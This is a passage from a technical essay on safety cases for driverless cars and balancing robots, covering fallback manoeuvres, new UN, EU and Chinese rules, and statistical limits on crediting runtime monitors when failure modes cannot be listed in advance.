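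The fall can do serious harm. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres hits the ground, or a person, with about 470 joules, the same energy it would have moving at 14 km/h. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall can also hit someone 1.7 metres away, so the separation distance of 1.1 metres calculated earlier for a robot arm would be too short, even if the robot stopped walking in time.

A better fallback is to kneel or sit down and then switch off, which is a category 1 stop. But this requires power, working joints, a sense of balance and a controller that can carry out the movement from any point in a stride, so all of these become part of the safety function. If a trained network keeps the robot balanced, the fallback relies on a learned component, and under ISO/IEC TR 5469 that network moves from usage level C or D to A1. Engineers could apply the idea behind Fallback-Safe MPC and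 allow only steps from which a simple, verified controller can still lower the robot to the ground. False alarms are also riskier than for a warehouse truck, because each one makes the robot attempt a manoeuvre that might end in a fall.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning they must keep balancing to stay upright, whether they move on legs or wheels. ISO's robotics committee was drafting it in 2025, and a new ISO standard typically takes about three years. Until it is published, makers that deploy such robots have to make their own case that kneeling works often enough, or keep people out of falling range.

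### What vehicle regulations require

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a safety case and show that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. In July, it said the regulation was expected to enter into force within about a month. The rules also require audited safety management and continuous reporting from the road (UN News, 2026).

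The regulation leaves much of the fallback to the safety case. It uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more modest than "minimal risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation sets out when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, for example in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum expected to vote on the guidance in March 2027.

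The draft reporting rules also have a gap. In April, the engineering association SAE pointed out that they required a report when a car fails to reach the condition, but not when it stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If the final text keeps this gap, a regulator could receive a high success rate for fallbacks that regularly end in fast lanes. The record that Shinde and colleagues propose would help because it includes where each vehicle stopped.

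EU Regulation 2022/1426 has applied since 2022 to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated valet parking. Manufacturers must describe their fallback strategy and the conditions for requesting remote help. They must also declare that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar situations. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed limits on the number of vehicles for valet parking.

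The EU definitions also restrict what happens after the stop. A remote operator is not allowed to drive the vehicle, but can ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, if that is safe. The Cruise car moved at twice that speed without a request from anyone. But the limit applies after a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the Cruise car was only beginning one, so the limit might not clearly cover a similar car.

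China's rules are more prescriptive but were not yet final in mid-2026. 凤凰网 reports that on 16 June the drafters of a mandatory national standard completed the version for approval. This draft requires a car that loses its data link or remote assistance to handle the situation with its own systems, which directly addresses the reported cause of the Wuhan stoppage. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

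The car blog post *根据自动驾驶新国标，当系统出现故障时，必须执行的“最小风险策略”包含哪些步骤？* (汽车显微镜, 2026) gives more detail but is weaker evidence than the legal text. It lists four steps: slow down gradually without hard braking, switch on the hazard lights, move to the emergency lane, and stop the car and lock the automated system until a person resets it. If traffic blocks the way, the car stops as far to the right as it can in its own lane. The maker must document the design and test data for the manoeuvre in its safety case.

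The third step requires the car to change lanes after a failure, possibly one of perception. According to the blog, this implies that makers will need several types of sensor, so that the car can still perceive enough after any single fault, even in extreme weather. That would help if a camera broke, but if the network has misread the scene with every sensor intact, as in the Cruise accident, a mandatory lane change could make things worse.

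## Can credit be justified when failure modes cannot be listed in advance?

A maker can justify some credit without a list of failure modes, because it can measure how often a monitor helps without knowing every reason the network fails. A claim of very high coverage is much harder to defend, because even a rare new kind of failure that the monitor misses can multiply the number of accidents.

### A share of an unknown list

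For hardware, diagnostic coverage is a share of a list of faults:

coverage = Σ (rate of fault × share of it detected) / Σ (rate of fault),

where both sums run over every fault on the list. For a network that misses pedestrians, engineers know only some of the triggering conditions, so both sums lack terms of unknown size.

Suppose the known conditions cause 100 misses over some distance, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The list of known conditions alone does not show how many more misses unlisted conditions cause. If they cause another 5, the true coverage is between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how many of those 5 the monitor catches. If they cause another 100, the true coverage is between 0.48 and 0.98.

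When engineers cannot list a failure mode because something relevant is missing from their model altogether, *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) calls this ontological uncertainty. Not knowing exactly how often the network fails in fog is an ordinary gap in knowledge, which more driving in fog will narrow. The paper compares ontological uncertainty to a model of two planets that orbit each other. More observations make the predicted orbits more accurate, until a third planet that nobody had included makes the model wrong.

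Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch, doubt that safeguards inside the vehicle can do much about failures that nobody listed in advance, because engineers can build in only what they know. The two expect more from watching vehicles in the field. If they are right, a runtime monitor deserves little credit for unlisted failures.

The objection is limited, though, because the true coverage is a definite number even if nobody can calculate it from a list of failure modes. It can be measured without the list, just as a pollster can measure support for a party without knowing every reason people have for voting.

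### Why a monitor cannot learn to recognise everything unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector does not need a list of failure modes, because it is meant to raise an alarm for any unfamiliar input. However, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can do this reliably in every possible setting, however much familiar data it has.

The proof turns on inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a dark patch on the road may be a shadow, which the network knows, or a hole, which it has never encountered. One in five familiar images shows such a patch, so does one in five unfamiliar images, and nothing in the images distinguishes them. Let α be the share of all images that are unfamiliar. The monitor can treat the patches in two ways:

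- If it accepts them, it wrongly accepts the holes, and its error rate is 0.2 × α.
- If it flags them, it wrongly flags the shadows, and its error rate is 0.2 × (1 − α).

Whether it is better to accept or flag the patches depends on α, the share of unfamiliar images. With 1% unfamiliar images, accepting the patches gives an error rate of 0.2%, and flagging them gives 19.8%. With 90% unfamiliar images, flagging is better. But the training data contain only familiar images, so the maker cannot estimate α from them, however many it collects. A cautious maker could always flag the patches, but the car would then raise a false alarm for a fifth of all familiar images.

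The error rate of any monitor trained this way is a straight line when plotted against α. In this example, the best achievable error rate rises from zero to 10% at α = 0.5 and then falls back to zero, so no single monitor can match it at every value of α. Fang and colleagues prove that learning is impossible unless the best achievable error rate is a straight line, a requirement they call the linear condition.

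They also show that the problem can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike. A finite set of training images leaves gaps, and the images do not determine whether an input in a gap is familiar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to a more lenient test, in which a detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

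Learning becomes possible again under certain restrictions. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera strictly meets this condition, but it can produce far too many different images for that to help. Another is that there are only a limited number of candidate distributions for the familiar data, provided that one rule can do nearly as well as possible on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at once. The researchers also expect detection to work when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work universally.

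Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more favorable result. They confirm that a lack of overlap alone does not make detection learnable, but show that a guaranteed minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does. With that guarantee, the monitor can accept every input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

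A safety case must also establish how much data is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri can give a number in advance only if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, and even then the number can be enormous. If each input consisted of just ten measurements, and the monitor needed an example for every combination of tenths of their ranges, it would need ten billion examples. Real data fill much less of the space, but the maker would have to show how much less. A monitor that uses two or three measurements, such as haze and brightness, would need far fewer examples than one that uses whole images.

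These theorems rule out a guarantee that rests only on familiar data, though a detector could still work well on real roads. The theorems do not apply to a lidar check that does not learn what is familiar and relies instead on the physical assumption that anything the car must not hit is solid and sticks up from the road.

### Many causes, few responses

For last-second guards, Bloomfield and Rushby report the answer that the car can only brake or swerve, whatever the cause. The lidar check suggests the same answer to the objection here. A network may miss a pedestrian because of a raincoat, low sun or something nobody has imagined, but in each case there is a solid object in the car's path and the car should brake. The maker can therefore list a few consequences instead of trying to list every cause.

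This is a strong argument because the short list also stays the same when the network changes. Retraining may change which people the network misses, but the harmful outcome is still a collision.

The argument shows that a monitor can operate without a list of causes, but it does not establish the monitor's coverage. The monitor in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues operated without such a list, yet its coverage fell when retraining changed the situations in which the car crashed.

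The list of consequences may also be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that the City of San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may cause a death without touching anyone, and a guard against collisions would not respond. In addition, a few responses are enough only if the guard picks the right one, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept the argument only if there is assurance that it always will.

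### Measuring coverage without a list

The maker can estimate the monitor's coverage by testing it on a random sample of the hazardous situations that the car actually encounters. By the zero-event formula, 30,000 such situations without an accident support a coverage of 0.9999. This figure accounts for unlisted causes, because they appear in the sample about as often as they do on the road.

Such a sample is hard to collect, and even a small change in hazardous situations after the test can make a high figure wrong. Suppose a new type of electric scooter becomes popular and creates a kind of situation that the test didn't include. This accounts for 1% of hazardous situations, and the monitor never helps in it.

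| Measured coverage | Accidents per 10,000 hazardous situations before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 199 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 101 |

The change adds 9% to the number of accidents if coverage is 0.90, but makes accidents about a hundred times more frequent if coverage is 0.9999. A maker that claims the higher coverage has to show that new kinds of situation will stay below roughly one in 10,000, which no test done before the change can show.

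### The chance of meeting something new

Staged tests are quicker than waiting for a random sample, but engineers can stage only the conditions they know about. They need an allowance for the rest, which Good-Turing estimation provides. Alan Turing developed it with I. J. Good during the Second World War, while working on the German Enigma cipher, to estimate the probability that they had already seen the next key.

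The probability that the next observation is of a new kind is about equal to the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. Suppose each observation is left out of the sample in turn. Its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind occurred once, so the share of observations that would have been new is the share whose kind occurred once.

Suppose engineers find 200 pedestrians whom the camera network missed and sort them by triggering condition:

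| Triggering condition | Misses |
|---|---|
| Low sun | 80 |
| Dark, wet clothing | 60 |
| Person partly hidden by a parked car | 40 |
| Person pushing a wheelchair | 12 |
| Eight other conditions, once each | 8 |

Eight of the 200 misses came from conditions that occurred only once, so about 4% of future misses should come from conditions not in the table. The maker can estimate coverage without listing those conditions by assuming that the monitor catches none of the misses they cause. If staged tests show that the monitor catches 95% of misses in the known conditions, the coverage is 0.96 × 0.95, or about 0.91.

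The 4% is only an estimate. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, give an upper bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

chance of something new ≤ share seen once + 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ) / m),

where m is the number of observations. At 95% confidence, 200 misses give a bound of 69%, which is nearly useless. With 10,000 misses, which take 100 million km to collect, and the same 4% seen once, the bound is 13%, and the defensible coverage is about 0.82. To shrink the added term to 0.0001, the maker would need about 8.5 billion misses. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible pattern of conditions, but a much tighter one would still leave 0.9999 far out of reach.

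*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that without assumptions about the underlying distribution, no method can always estimate the chance of something new to within a small percentage of its true value. The proof uses pairs of cases that can produce identical samples even though the chance of something new is 1.4 times as high in one as in the other. An error of that size hardly matters when the chance is 4% and the claim is modest, but it can determine whether the car meets its target when the whole safety case depends on a chance of one in 10,000.

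The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. The estimated chance of something new is 100% if they count every miss as its own condition, because no two scenes are identical, and zero if they put all misses under "pedestrian missed". *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a similar effect in data from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting 1,533 recordings by activity alone gave 14 groups. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78 groups and raised the share of recordings in groups with few recordings. With a still finer division, about 95% of recordings were in groups of fewer than five.

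That 95% does not measure how often a model fails, because a model may handle a rare combination well. Pal and colleagues also calculated it from observed frequencies, which give groups that never appeared a share of zero. For a monitor, it makes sense to group two misses only if there is reason to expect the monitor to do equally well on both. Low sun on a dry road and low sun on a wet one may need separate rows, because reflections can affect the lidar too.

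### Heavy tails

How much is left to find depends on whether the rare conditions are few or many. In a heavy-tailed distribution, each rare condition is negligible alone, but there are so many that together they cause a large share of the failures. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that driving has such a distribution, because difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers examine more of them.

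Suppose the network misses one pedestrian per 10,000 km. Ten common conditions cause half of the misses, and 100,000 rare conditions, all equally frequent, cause the other half. After 100 million km, the engineers have recorded 10,000 misses. They repair the network for every condition they have met, and each repair works perfectly. The repairs cover all ten common conditions but only about 4,900 of the rare ones, so the network still misses one pedestrian per 21,000 km, about half the original rate.

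If 100 rare conditions caused that second half, each would have turned up about 50 times, and the engineers would have repaired them all.

The method in ISO 21448 moves unknown hazardous scenarios into the known area one by one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that if the distribution of these scenarios has a heavy tail, finding enough of them for high confidence may cost more than any maker can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

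Good-Turing estimation would at least reveal the problem. In the example, about 4,760 of the 10,000 misses would belong to conditions seen only once, so the method would correctly estimate that 48% of the original misses come from conditions still unknown. Mossel and Ohannessian note that the estimate has low relative error for heavy-tailed distributions but can fail for some light-tailed ones. The method is therefore most dependable for heavy tails, which are the worst case for the maker.

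A heavy tail of rare failure conditions also strengthens the case for a monitor that works regardless of what caused the failure. Repairing the network removes one condition at a time, but a lidar check that catches 90% of misses, whatever their cause, would cut the accident rate tenfold whether or not the tail is heavy. The maker would still have to show that the check catches 90% of misses in the tail, despite having at most one or two examples of each condition there.

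### Narrowing the task

A developer can also change the system's task so that a simple monitor is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on a dedicated track or on rails. Gansch and Adee likewise recommend preventing uncertainty, for instance by restricting the operational design domain, before trying to tolerate it.

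But a restriction excludes only the conditions that engineers thought to exclude. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that even in simple environments, vehicles have to cope with conditions nobody has tested them in. A rule against driving in fog and snow does not protect against a mattress falling off a van on a clear day. The car must also be able to detect when a restriction applies, for example by recognizing fog.

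Some restrictions protect against failures whose causes nobody has listed. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 1.1 metres from 15 km/h, and at the lower speed it has less than a tenth of the energy if it hits somebody. These figures don't depend on why the network failed. Fences and separate lanes also keep people away from the vehicle regardless of what they are wearing. A maker that wants credit for a narrower task can therefore argue more convincingly from speed and separation than from a list of excluded weather conditions.

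The price is usefulness. A shuttle at 15 km/h on its own track may be easy to defend, but it doesn't replace a taxi.

### Provisional credit

If no test before release can establish whether the credit is justified, the maker might claim it for a limited period and revise it as the fleet drives. Safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 already requires, would show when a revision is due.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a version of this for conventional systems, which they call bootstrapping. A fleet may need to run for a billion hours over its lifetime without a critical failure. In the first year, only a few copies of the system are in service, so confidence for about 100,000 hours may be enough. Given strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of testing can support that confidence. The first year's operation then supports the claim for the second year, when more copies are running, and so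 on.

The calculation depends on the prior assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for it. Without that assurance, a failure-free record gives only about even odds of another failure-free period of the same length, and a growing fleet reaches that length quickly.

Field data also arrive slowly when failures are rare. The improved network described at the start produces one hazardous situation per 10 million km and needs a coverage of 0.90. A fleet of 500 cars that each drive 200 km a day meets one such situation every 100 days on average. If the true coverage is only 0.50, accidents are five times as frequent as the maker claims. After 500 days and five hazardous situations, three accidents would be strong evidence against the claim, since a monitor with a coverage of 0.90 would allow three or more less than 1% of the time. But even with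 a true coverage of 0.50, the chance of at least three accidents by then is only 50%.

A fleet of 20,000 cars encounters five such situations in less than two weeks. The evidence still consists of three accidents, and the larger fleet will have more accidents before anyone can change the software.

Better indicators change before anyone is hurt. Engineers can count how often the lidar detects a person whom the network missed, or measure how close the car comes to a pedestrian before it brakes. The Good-Turing estimate could also be an indicator. If the share of misses that are of a new kind rises from 4% in January to 10% in July, then the streets or the network have changed and the old coverage figure is suspect. These indicators are useful only to the extent that they correlate with accidents. They also depend on someone recognising an unlisted failure in the recordings, which is hardest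 when every sensor missed it.

Provisional credit therefore works best when added to a safety claim that is already defensible for a small, slow fleet. It is a poor reason to start driving, because the missing evidence would come from the first people exposed to an unlisted failure.

### An overturned lorry, a flooded road and a person under the car

In June 2020, a Tesla on a motorway in Taiwan drove into a lorry that was lying on its side. A network trained on upright lorries may not recognise the roof of one. A geometric lidar check does not have to recognise an object as a lorry, so it could detect something that large and solid from far away, although the car would still not brake if its braking system were tuned to ignore stationary objects. Of the three cases, a check on consequences handles this one best. Barring the system from motorways would help too, but barring it from "roads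 with overturned lorries" would not, because the car would have to detect the lorry first.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the crash to motivate another kind of monitor, which continually predicts what the sensors should report next. If a vehicle that the car has been following disappears, the prediction fails, and the car can infer that something it has not detected is blocking the view. It can then slow down or change lanes. This monitor needs no list of hidden objects, but if the system cannot perceive white lorries against clouds, it predicts an empty road, its sensors appear to confirm the prediction, and the monitor raises no alarm before the collision.

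The lidar check misses a flooded road because still water is flat. A monitor could measure drag on the wheels, but by then the car is already in the water. Restricting where cars drive is more effective here. The operator can keep cars away from low-lying roads after heavy rain, and once one car has found the water, it can warn the others. This protects the rest of the fleet within minutes, much faster than revising a coverage figure.

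The hardest case is the 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman trapped under it. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included pedestrians thrown under the wheels. After braking, the car should have stayed where it was, but a list of responses containing only braking and swerving would omit that option. The wheel-slip check did not depend on identifying the cause, but it acted too late to prevent the dragging. Driving more slowly might have prevented the first impact. Cruise's recall addressed the error only after this injury.

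Statistics would not have revealed any of the three in advance. If each made up one in 100,000 hazardous situations, a random sample of 30,000 would have about a one in four chance of including any given one. Each would change the coverage by at most 0.00001, so a maker can reasonably leave any one of them out of its calculation, but it has to account for the thousands of others like them.

### Defeaters and remaining doubt

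A safety case should state that unlisted failures may exist. Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, includes this doubt formally in the assessment. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method requires engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, and to answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement.

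The defeater "there is a triggering condition that nobody has thought of" is almost certainly true for a network that detects pedestrians, so a claim that the monitor catches 95% of misses in all conditions cannot be indefeasible. A claim that it prevents at least 82% of accidents on the current streets, with 13% of misses set aside for unknown conditions, is more robust. Discovering a new condition does not refute this claim as long as all new conditions together account for no more than 13% of misses.

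Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, try to make the argument more complete. They divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and examine each stage under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Analysts can use this to notice that nobody has examined, say, the labelling of test data, but not to discover the raincoat at dusk, because they still have to think of what belongs under a heading such as "environment". Chen and colleagues also list the handling of residual doubt among the remaining weaknesses of Assurance 2.0.

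Engineers use the term assurance uncertainty for doubt about the safety argument, as distinct from doubt about the car. A maker may have measured a coverage of 0.9999 and still be unsure whether the test sample was random or the labels were right. Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance that some such flaw makes the figure worthless, and assumes that the monitor would then prevent nothing. The assessor should expect a coverage of at most 0.99, however good the test result was. To defend 0.9999, the maker would have to reduce the total doubt about its argument to below one in 10,000. For a claim of 0.90, a few per cent of doubt is acceptable, provided that the measured coverage is a few points higher than the claim.
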